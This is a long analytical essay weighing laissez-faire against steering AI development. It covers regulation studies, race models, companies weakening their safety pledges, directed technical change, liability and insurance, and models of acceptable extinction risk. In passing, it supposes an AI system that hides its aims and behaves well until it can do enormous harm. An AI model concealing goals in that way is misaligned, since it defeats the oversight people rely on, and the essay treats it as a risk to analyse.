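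The million apps that left had a combined market share of only about 3%, so losing them might not matter much. The apps that never appeared matter more. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of all new apps. The law prevented successful apps as well as failures, evidently because developers found it hard to predict which apps would succeed, as Hayek would have expected. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers will eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

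The weak point is the lack of a control group, because the law applies to anyone who handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the developer is. Within a year, 42% of the apps from EU developers had gone, but the figures for six countries outside the EU, among them India and Japan, ranged from 38% to 50%. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected the whole world, but something else could have removed the apps. A good candidate, proposed in a response from the University of Oxford (2022), is Google's clear-out of old and low-quality apps at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, over a month before the law took effect, and Apple's store had no similar collapse.

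This criticism weakens the estimate for new apps less, because by late 2018 the rate of new apps had halved on Apple's store as well as on Google's. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. It's reasonable to believe that the GDPR reduced the number of new apps, but not that it removed a third of the existing ones.

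For AI, the study is most relevant to rules that would apply to every small business building a product on someone else's model. It is little help in judging rules for the few companies that train the leading models, because they already spend billions of dollars and a few million more for compliance would not deter them.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied something closer to a natural experiment. A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The researchers matched tax records to patents for 182,347 companies between 1994 and 2007. Larger companies were more likely to hold a patent, but the share with a patent dropped sharply just below 50 employees, where growing would trigger the new duties.

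Companies of that size might simply be different, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what happened when demand grew in a company's export markets. Most companies patented more, but the increase was much smaller among those with 45 to 49 employees. Using these results in a model of the whole economy, they estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

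The drop below the threshold is good evidence that rules can discourage innovation, though the 5.7% figure depends on the model. But Aghion and colleagues found a fall only in incremental patents, not in radical ones, which they identified by later citations and the novelty of the text. This may be because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway wants an innovation big enough to make crossing worthwhile. The finding weakens the argument that regulation will prevent major breakthroughs. The study also concerns labour law, which has purposes of its own, and doesn't measure what workers gained from it.

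Its lesson for AI is mainly about where to set legal thresholds. A law that applies above a certain number of employees, or a certain amount of computing power, gives developers a reason to stay just below that threshold. Lawmakers can reduce the damage by phasing duties in gradually. For the most dangerous systems, however, they may want developers to stay below the threshold.

### The power to direct AI

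Defenders of laissez-faire share many pessimists' fear of concentrated power, but think that deliberately shaping AI would concentrate power further. A government that could decide who builds AI, and for what, would hold a power that many rulers would like to abuse. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), the bill would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. The institute regards this as an unprecedented expansion of state power over technology and speech.

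The argument applies even if the current government can be trusted. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that a later administration will use a well-intentioned regulatory choke point for political ends. An official with the power to refuse licences to unsafe models can also refuse one because a model's answers embarrass the president. The institute prefers that companies voluntarily show new models to government testers a few weeks before release.

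Laissez-faire wouldn't necessarily spread power widely. If training a leading model costs billions of dollars, a few companies may end up with the kind of power that supporters of laissez-faire don't want governments to have. Supporters usually answer that companies have rivals and can't imprison anyone, while a state has no competitor at home. This is persuasive as long as several companies have similar capabilities, but it would fail if one of them gained a large lead, or if AI gave its owner the means of coercion that only states have now.

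The strength of this argument depends on the kind of shaping. A research grant or an inducement prize gives officials hardly any power over those who don't want the money. A duty to report accidents gives officials a little power, and a licensing agency gives them a great deal. Someone who finds the argument convincing should therefore object much more to a Department of Artificial Intelligence than to publicly funded safety research.

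### Rivalry with other countries

Politicians in both American parties cite foreign competition as a reason for laissez-faire. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, an opinion article by Rep. Liccardo, a California Democrat, says that no amount of regulation will stop AI, and that slowing down will let China write the rules for the next century. A related argument is that if one country makes their work difficult, AI companies and researchers will move to one that doesn't.

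The argument holds only if rivals won't hold back, the proposed rules would significantly slow domestic companies, and being ahead matters. The second premise is often the weakest. A duty to publish safety tests might delay a model by days, while a ban on large data centres could delay it by years. People who use the argument against a particular rule rarely estimate the delay that rule would cause, though they should.

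Even if all three premises hold, they support whatever policies make the country win, which aren't necessarily laissez-faire. These might include subsidies, controls on chip exports and government laboratories. China itself regulates AI, and the James Madison Institute thinks that even China's lighter rules have become a bottleneck for developers. A country could therefore regulate a good deal and still keep up.

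Like Dafoe's account of competition, the argument applies mainly to restraint by one side. Believers in the race reply that the other side would cheat on any agreement. How strong that reply is depends on whether each side could detect the other's violations. If the danger is a system that nobody can control, winning the race offers little protection, because the system would harm people in the winning country too.

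### When one error is too many

Trial and error works only if people survive their errors and learn from them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what happens when they don't, imagining invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. Once drawn, a ball can't be put back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

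Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Szilard could have tried to keep the secret, but other scientists would have found it too. Governments could have banned glass, but pieces would have remained everywhere. Most people would never have used such a bomb, but a few would have, and they would have destroyed cities.

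Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, the world can't reliably solve its collective problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as destruction at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it's true.

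The good record of past technology is less comforting on this view. Suppose that each major invention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a black ball, meaning one that causes disaster, independently of the others. The chance of getting through 100 inventions without a disaster is 0.999^100, or about 90%, so a long safe run would be unsurprising. The chance of getting through 1,000 is only about 37%. A policy of trying everything and correcting mistakes afterwards would have an excellent record until the first disaster.

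Bostrom writes that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general ability to deal with "black balls", or catastrophic technologies, that individuals could use. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that this surveillance would probably do more harm than good, even judged only by whether it prevents catastrophe. A state that watches everyone could become a permanent tyranny. It might not use its power to stop a plague, and might even start one to keep control. The essay argues instead for fast, decentralised progress, which could deliver vaccines, protective equipment and other defences in time.

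Critics in the discussion below the essay pointed out that Bostrom analyses surveillance more than he recommends it, and that he also discusses its dangers. They questioned the hope for antidotes too, since billions of people would still need vaccinating after a vaccine was invented, and an attacker may need to succeed only once while the defence has to work everywhere. The essay's author answered that a true antidote must be cheap enough to counter the weapon. If a virus costs $5 per infection, for example, a vaccine might have to cost $1 per dose. This definition is fair, but it gives no reason to expect the antidote to arrive first.

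The reply succeeds against total surveillance, which could itself become a permanent catastrophe. That risk belongs in C and may well outweigh the benefit. But Bostrom also describes narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machine. These would interfere with a small number of laboratories and leave everyone else alone. Advanced AI is currently more like those laboratories than like glass and batteries, because only a few companies can train a leading model, but that no longer helps once a developer has published a dangerous one.

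Thierer accepts that some technologies, such as autonomous weapons, call for precaution, but he has stated his test for the most extreme controls in two ways. In the Technology Liberation Front essay, he allows them when a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic "or" directly threatening to life. In the R Street Institute interview, the harm has to be highly probable, immediate, irreversible "and" catastrophic. Suppose that publishing a certain model carries a 2% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. The first version would permit strict controls on the model because the disaster would be catastrophic, but the second would rule them out until the disaster became highly probable.

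## The case that markets alone will misdirect AI

Hayek's defence of markets relies on prices, and prices leave out whatever nobody has to pay for. Critics of laissez-faire expect AI companies to take too many risks, put too much research into replacing workers, and neglect work that mostly benefits people who aren't their customers. These problems would arise even if the companies' managers were well-meaning and clever. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that new technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation matters because it changes where the money is.

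### Why rivals take too little care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several developers compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each developer is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

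Each developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A developer doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is high, capabilities vary widely, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Suppose two developers have μ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable either is. If both are completely safe, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises to about 51%, a gain worth 0.01. It also takes on a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss, so it cuts safety, and its rival reasons the same way. Both keep cutting until their safety level, s,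 is 0.5. Winning is then worth only 0.5, so another one-point cut would gain 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, the same as the expected loss.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing its own choice alone. Each still wins half the time, as when both were careful, but now half of all races end in disaster, so the race is worth 0.25 to each instead of 0.5. The problem arises even though the developers count a disaster as a total loss for themselves. If a disaster also hurt outsiders, society would lose more, but the developers would behave the same way.

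With n developers who know nothing about capabilities, the equilibrium is s = μ/(en), capped at 1. The table applies this formula to a few cases, along with the model's formulas for developers who know only their own capability and for those who know everyone's.

| Developers | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | Disaster if each knows its own | Disaster if all know everyone's |
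|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The danger usually grows with the number of rivals and always falls as enmity between them falls. Surprisingly, it also grows when developers know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A developer that knows it is weak will gamble to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. However, if skill matters a great deal and developers know only their own capability, extra rivals can reduce the risk, because the winner is then likely to be strong enough not to need to gamble.

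The information in this model is about capability, so the result is not an argument against publishing safety practices. The model's most doubtful assumption is that the winner takes everything. Several companies now sell similar AI systems, and a company that finishes a month late still has a business, so it has less reason to take desperate gambles. The assumption would become more realistic if AI took over AI research and a small lead grew into a large one.

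### Safety promises that depend on competitors

The clearest evidence of racing is in companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company would also remain more protective than the rival.

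Anthropic's 2023 policy included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem", in which a careful company that stopped would leave the least careful ones to set the pace.

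Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. Neither promise applies when careless rivals are close behind, which is when the race model predicts the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is a much weaker assurance.

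Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because of competition, but also because it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds and because a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recalls that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Some people had nevertheless relied on the old policy. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees describing it more than a dozen times as binding the company to the mast.

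The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. The institute campaigns against the race to superintelligence, but the published policies of OpenAI and Anthropic support this finding.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another. David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know their endorsement was a bid for regulatory capture. A more charitable explanation is that a company in a race can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by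 slowing down first.

Competition can also reward caution. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, those companies became much more interested in the practice. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Amodei still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Pressure from recruits probably works best for precautions that they can see and that cost little, which a long delay to a leading model does not, since it is expensive and hard for outsiders to value.

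### How research follows the larger market

Markets also influence which technologies researchers work on. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that can use clean or dirty technology. Scientists choose whichever line of research pays more, and the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

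Here c and d stand for the clean and dirty sectors, Π is the expected profit from research, and η is the chance that a research project succeeds. For each sector, p is the price of its output, L is the number of workers using its machines, and A is the quality of its existing technology. The constant α reflects how much machines contribute to production.

The price term favours the backward sector, because its output is scarce and therefore expensive. The last two terms favour the advanced sector, where researchers have a larger market and better technology to build on. If buyers can easily switch between the two, the advanced sector attracts more research, which extends its lead. Under laissez-faire, all research in the model stays in dirty technology until the environment collapses.

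A numerical example shows why a temporary subsidy can be enough. Suppose α is one third, research is equally likely to succeed in both sectors, and the elasticity of substitution (how readily buyers switch when relative prices change) is 4. The profit ratio is then roughly the square of the quality ratio. If clean technology is half as good as dirty technology, clean research earns about a quarter as much, so a government would have to quadruple its profits to attract scientists. If they then improve clean technology by 10% a year while dirty technology stands still, it catches up in about eight years, and the subsidy can end because scientists now prefer clean research without it.

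Delaying the subsidy makes it more expensive. If the government waits five years while dirty technology improves by 10% a year, the subsidy must initially multiply clean profits by about ten and last about 13 years.

Whether a temporary push is enough depends on how easily clean technology can replace dirty technology. If the two are only weak substitutes, growth in the clean sector also raises demand for dirty products, and the government has to intervene permanently. If they are complements, meaning buyers need both together, only an end to economic growth prevents disaster. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, 2022) reports ample evidence that innovation responds to incentives such as higher energy prices. For example, air conditioners became more efficient after oil prices rose in the 1970s. This is good evidence that financial incentives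 steer research, but weaker evidence that a temporary push has lasting effects.

### AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them

Erik Brynjolfsson worries about a similar bias in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. He thinks AI researchers, business executives and policymakers are too interested in machines that imitate people. He asks readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every task Greeks did then, such as herding sheep and making pottery. People would have had plenty of leisure, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from doing new things. Brynjolfsson adds that workers keep their bargaining power when AI assists them but lose it when AI replaces them. The argument about gradual disempowerment starts from the same point.

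Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo make the economic case in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2020). Automation takes tasks away from workers, and new tasks give them work again. Automation can also help workers if it cuts costs enough that the economy grows and demand for labour rises elsewhere. The worst kind of automation is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces, so it displaces them without creating much new wealth. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they studied American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. These estimates show that automation can hurt workers on balance, but industrial robots are too narrow a technology to show how often AI will.

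Replacing a worker with a machine can be profitable for the employer but wasteful for society. If a worker costs $50,000 a year and a machine can do the same job for $45,000, the employer saves $5,000 by switching. But if the worker's next best job would produce work worth only $35,000, society has spent $45,000 to free up $35,000 of labour and is $10,000 worse off. Taxes encourage such choices. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25% and, after the tax cuts of 2017, equipment and software at about 5%.

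Lower wages aren't necessarily a market failure, since what a worker loses, customers or shareholders may gain. *Steering Technological Progress*, by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argues that if governments could compensate workers at no cost, the best policy would be to build whatever AI produced the most and share the proceeds. Because real tax and welfare systems are costly and incomplete, it can be worth giving up some output for technology that raises the demand for labour. This argument is stronger where the safety net is weaker. But once AI has made labour worth very little, steering achieves less and redistribution becomes the better policy.

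The theory of directed technical change gives some reason to think that a temporary push towards assistive AI could have lasting effects, but the comparison with energy is imperfect. A better coal plant does little for solar panels, whereas a better general-purpose model can improve both AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them, so neither kind is likely to build up knowledge that the other can't use. This makes a bad direction easier to reverse, but the effect of a subsidy may also fade when the money stops.

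Critics object that nobody can tell in advance whether an AI tool will replace workers or assist them. In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb discuss London's taxi drivers, who spent years memorising the city's streets. Satellite navigation automated that skill, which hurt the drivers who had it but let many other people earn a living by driving. The customer-support assistant that helped novices most could similarly make experienced agents less valuable. Even a tool that makes workers faster can reduce their number, depending on how much more of the work customers buy when it gets cheaper.

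This objection is strong against an agency that would approve assistive products and tax the rest, but much weaker against policies that don't require anyone to classify AI. For instance, a government could tax labour and machinery more equally and let employers decide which to use. It could also pay for research on tasks that nobody can do yet, where there are no workers to replace.

### Work that nobody can sell

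Some useful research goes unfunded because no single company would gain enough to pay for it. Suppose a method for detecting hidden aims in AI systems would cost $60 million to develop and would save each of four leading companies $20 million. Together they would gain $80 million, but none would pay for it alone, and each would prefer that another did. The public might gain far more than all four companies combined, but none of that gain would appear in the companies' accounts.

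Companies pay for safety research that improves their products, but as Dafoe pointed out, some dangers won't hurt sales until it is too late. In the Future of Life Institute's review, existential safety, meaning preparation for the most extreme risks, was the industry's weakest area. No company scored above C− in it, and most got D or worse.

Useful inventions also tend to enrich other people more than their inventors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators had kept only about 2% of the total value of their innovations since 1948. This is a reason for society to support research in general, including research that makes AI more capable, so it doesn't justify slowing AI down. The case for funding is strongest where inventors can keep almost none of the value they create.

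Shared data is a good example. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learned from about 170,000 structures in a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971, mostly with public money. A company that paid to produce those structures would have wanted to keep them secret. Hospitals have a similar problem with medical records. Each would benefit from a large shared collection, but a hospital that contributes takes on the cost and privacy risk itself, while most of the benefit goes to others.

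Poor regions lack useful tools for a different reason. Companies build what customers can pay for, even when something else would create more value. If an AI adviser cost $100 million to build and was worth $10 to each of 50 million farmers, it would create $500 million of value. But if each farmer could afford only $1, sales would bring in $50 million, and no profit-seeking company would build it. Medicine has had this problem for decades. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2002 that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs marketed between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. The gap may be smaller for AI, because adapting an existing model to another language or crop costs far less than developing a drug, though someone still has to collect local data and check the advice.

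### Bargaining, liability and insurance

Defenders of laissez-faire reply that people can often deal with externalities without officials directing the technology. Ronald Coase explained how in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops, the two can agree on a fence or a smaller herd, with either one paying the other. This works if the law is clear about who has which rights and if bargaining takes little time and money. Likewise, a newspaper can license its articles to an AI company, and a town can ask for payment before accepting a data centre. But billions of people can't negotiate with a developer over a small risk of a pandemic, and future generations can't negotiate at all.

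Liability doesn't require an agreement beforehand, and in principle it can even stop a race. Armstrong and colleagues leave it out of their model, but it is easy to add. Let a winner that causes a disaster also pay a penalty, L, measured as a multiple of the prize. In the example with two developers, the equilibrium becomes

s = 1/2 + L/(1 + L)

up to the maximum of 1. A penalty worth half the prize raises safety from 0.5 to about 0.83, and a penalty worth the whole prize makes both developers completely safe. Nobody has to tell them what to build or how.

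But the penalty, like any liability, deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. L is close to zero for a start-up whose only valuable asset is its chance of winning. The threat of a lawsuit also deters no one from risking a disaster that would destroy the courts.

Insurance can extend liability to companies that couldn't pay damages by themselves. It can also make them safer, because an insurer has reason to inspect what it covers. Starting in 1866, when boilers in the United States often exploded, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it insured and required owners to meet its standards to get cover. Boilers suited this system because there were many of them and they failed often enough for insurers to learn what made them dangerous.

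AI is harder to insure when one fault can affect every customer at once, because an insurer that can survive a claim from one of its 10,000 clients might not survive the same claim from all of them. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Insurers may become more willing to cover AI as they gather data on common accidents, but they have no claims record for a catastrophe that has never happened.

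The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a company causes a small accident, courts would also charge it for the larger disaster it had risked. The developer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage creates an expected loss of $1 billion. If the same carelessness also has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident, a court could add $5 billion to the damages for that accident. The developer would then expect to pay an extra $1 billion (20% of $5 billion), which equals the expected loss from the larger risk.

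Weil's proposal works only if smaller accidents come before a disaster. A system that behaves well until it can do enormous harm might not cause any. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hadn't occurred. The US Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards should exceed nine times the compensation for actual harm, but if the minor accident did $50 million of damage, Weil's award would be 100 times that.

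Nuclear power is the closest precedent. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together these cover about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about costs beyond that. Operators therefore don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents, and the government relies on licences and inspections to prevent them. Liability and insurance can provide most of the incentive to prevent AI accidents that a company and its insurers can pay for. For larger accidents, something else has to make the developer careful beforehand.

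### When governments cause the race or make it worse

Governments are partly responsible for the failures that critics blame on markets. The United States has made dominance in AI a national goal, and when Anthropic rewrote its policy, it observed that the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Rivalry between states also limits what companies can do. Amodei warned in his September essay that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would overtake them. Where officials encourage a race through subsidies, military contracts or talk of victory, laissez-faire would remove one of its causes. The tax advantage for machinery is also a government policy, and a believer in free markets could support abolishing it.

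AI companies would compete for customers, investors and researchers even without government encouragement. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) names commercial incentives as a cause of the race to the bottom. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers race without any government.

The economist Harold Demsetz objected more generally in 1969 that critics compare real markets with ideal governments. A market failure justifies intervention only if actual officials would do better. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) shows how officials could do worse. In its model of a short race, developers who ignore safety move v times as fast but may lose everything in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is below 1 − 1/v, developers as a group are better off taking the risk, and punishing them lowers total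 welfare. If it is between 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v), they would be better off as a group if they were safe, but competition leads them to take the risk anyway. Above 1 − 1/(3v), they choose safety without regulation.

With v at 1.5, the two boundaries are about 33% and 78%. A regulator that punished all risk-taking would therefore do harm whenever the risk was below 33%, and the regulator may have no way to estimate the risk early in a technology's life. Han and colleagues would instead let developers choose whether to make binding safety commitments, and punish only those who broke them.

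The threshold for leaving developers alone, a 33% risk of disaster, is so high because the model counts only the developers' own gains and losses. If a disaster also did outsiders damage worth 100 times the prize, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%. No regulator can measure a risk that small with any confidence, so regulators would sometimes stop harmless systems and allow dangerous ones. In that example, wrongly allowing a system can do 100 times as much harm as wrongly stopping one, which loses at most the prize.

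## Weighing the cost of delay against the risk of disaster

Regulators and developers have to make decisions about an AI system before they know whether it is dangerous. Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk is worth taking and how long to wait. The risk they would accept ranges from almost none to 97%, mostly because they disagree about what AI would give people and which people count.

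### Why "better safe than sorry" is not enough

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong one. Under the weak form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form, in the Wingspread statement, isn't limited to serious harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The 2023 pause letter took a similar position on AI. Its central demand, which Struckman and Kupiec quote, was that people should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable.

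In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong form of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". He points out that regulation and inaction both create risks, so a regulator who must avoid every risk can't choose either. A ban on advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also prevent a cure for cancer.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain of the same size, they assume that nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The same habits can make people too relaxed about AI, since nobody can remember an AI catastrophe.

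The objection works against a rule that forbids all risk. It is much weaker against the Rio version, and Sunstein himself accepts that even a low risk of disaster can justify regulation. Comparing the risks of acting with the risks of waiting is harder.

### How much danger faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, modelled the trade between growth and extinction. In the model, AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and each year of using it brings a chance δ that everyone dies. To keep things simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and society chooses only how many years' worth to take. It should stop when

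v(c) = g/δ

Here c is consumption per person, and v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It equals u(c)/(u′(c) × c), where u(c) is the wellbeing people get from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from consuming slightly more. Another year of AI adds g to consumption but brings a δ chance of losing something worth v(c), so it is worthwhile only while δ × v(c) is less than g.

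A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by common estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is now about 6. If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should use AI until growing wealth has raised v(c) to 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Consumption would then have to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, however rich people become. v(c) then reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%, so society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, and society should never start. Jones admits that both values of δ are made up.

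A second version of the model offers a single choice between adopting AI, with a one-off risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table shows the largest risk worth taking under different assumptions about what AI brings.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 5% | 2% |
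| 10% growth and 200-year lives | 57% | 29% | 27% |
| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7% | 3% |
| Unlimited consumption and 200-year lives | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because people don't tire of them as they tire of extra consumption. Someone with a comfortable house gains little from a second house but may gain a great deal from another hundred years of life. Economists usually assume that γ is above 1. Jones finds a value of 1 or less unappealing because it implies that society should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited consumption. If he is right, wealth alone justifies a risk of only a few per cent, and the case for taking a large risk depends almost entirely on medical advances that lengthen lives.

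The medical benefits might be much smaller than Jones supposes. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected rapid AI progress to raise American life expectancy in 2100 from 85 to 95, and growth in rich countries to reach 5%. With those figures and γ at 2, Jones's formula puts the highest acceptable risk of extinction at about 9%. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster were 5% and 10%, so a small change in any of these guesses would reverse the decision.

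Jones leaves out spending on safety and the possibility of waiting until AI is less dangerous. Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes the option to pause. After Houlden corrected an error in the code, the results showed that pausing was best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, and weighing it that way would lower all the limits in the table.

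### Why a more powerful technology may call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to have many harmful uses. In their model, each sector can keep its old technology or switch to the new one. If the harmful uses appear, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after discovering that chatbots harm learning.

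Let O be a sector's output with the old technology and N its output with the new one. In their numerical example, the sector should switch only when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − gO) + (d − 1)N/(ρ − gN)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss. On the right, μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The sum in square brackets is the value of the old technology that the sector would lose plus the net damage from being stuck with the new one. The damage is d times the sector's output, ρ is the discount rate, and gO and gN are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

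In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth from a new technology can justify adopting it more slowly. They assume an initial 20% probability that the technology is capable of causing a disaster, which would then arrive at a rate of 5% a year. After a disaster, a sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back to the old one. Damage ranges from one to five times output, the discount rate is 4% a year, and the old technology's productivity grows at 2% a year. If the new technology's productivity grows at 2.6% a year, the optimal path reaches full adoption after about 40 years. At 3.8%, it takes almost 60.

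This happens because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. A net loss that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6% has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about $71. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is $500. The benefits also become more valuable, but they last so long that postponing them for a few years loses relatively little of their value. The effect is strongest in dangerous sectors. By the same formula, the safest sectors should begin using the faster-growing technology after about nine years and the slower one after about 18.

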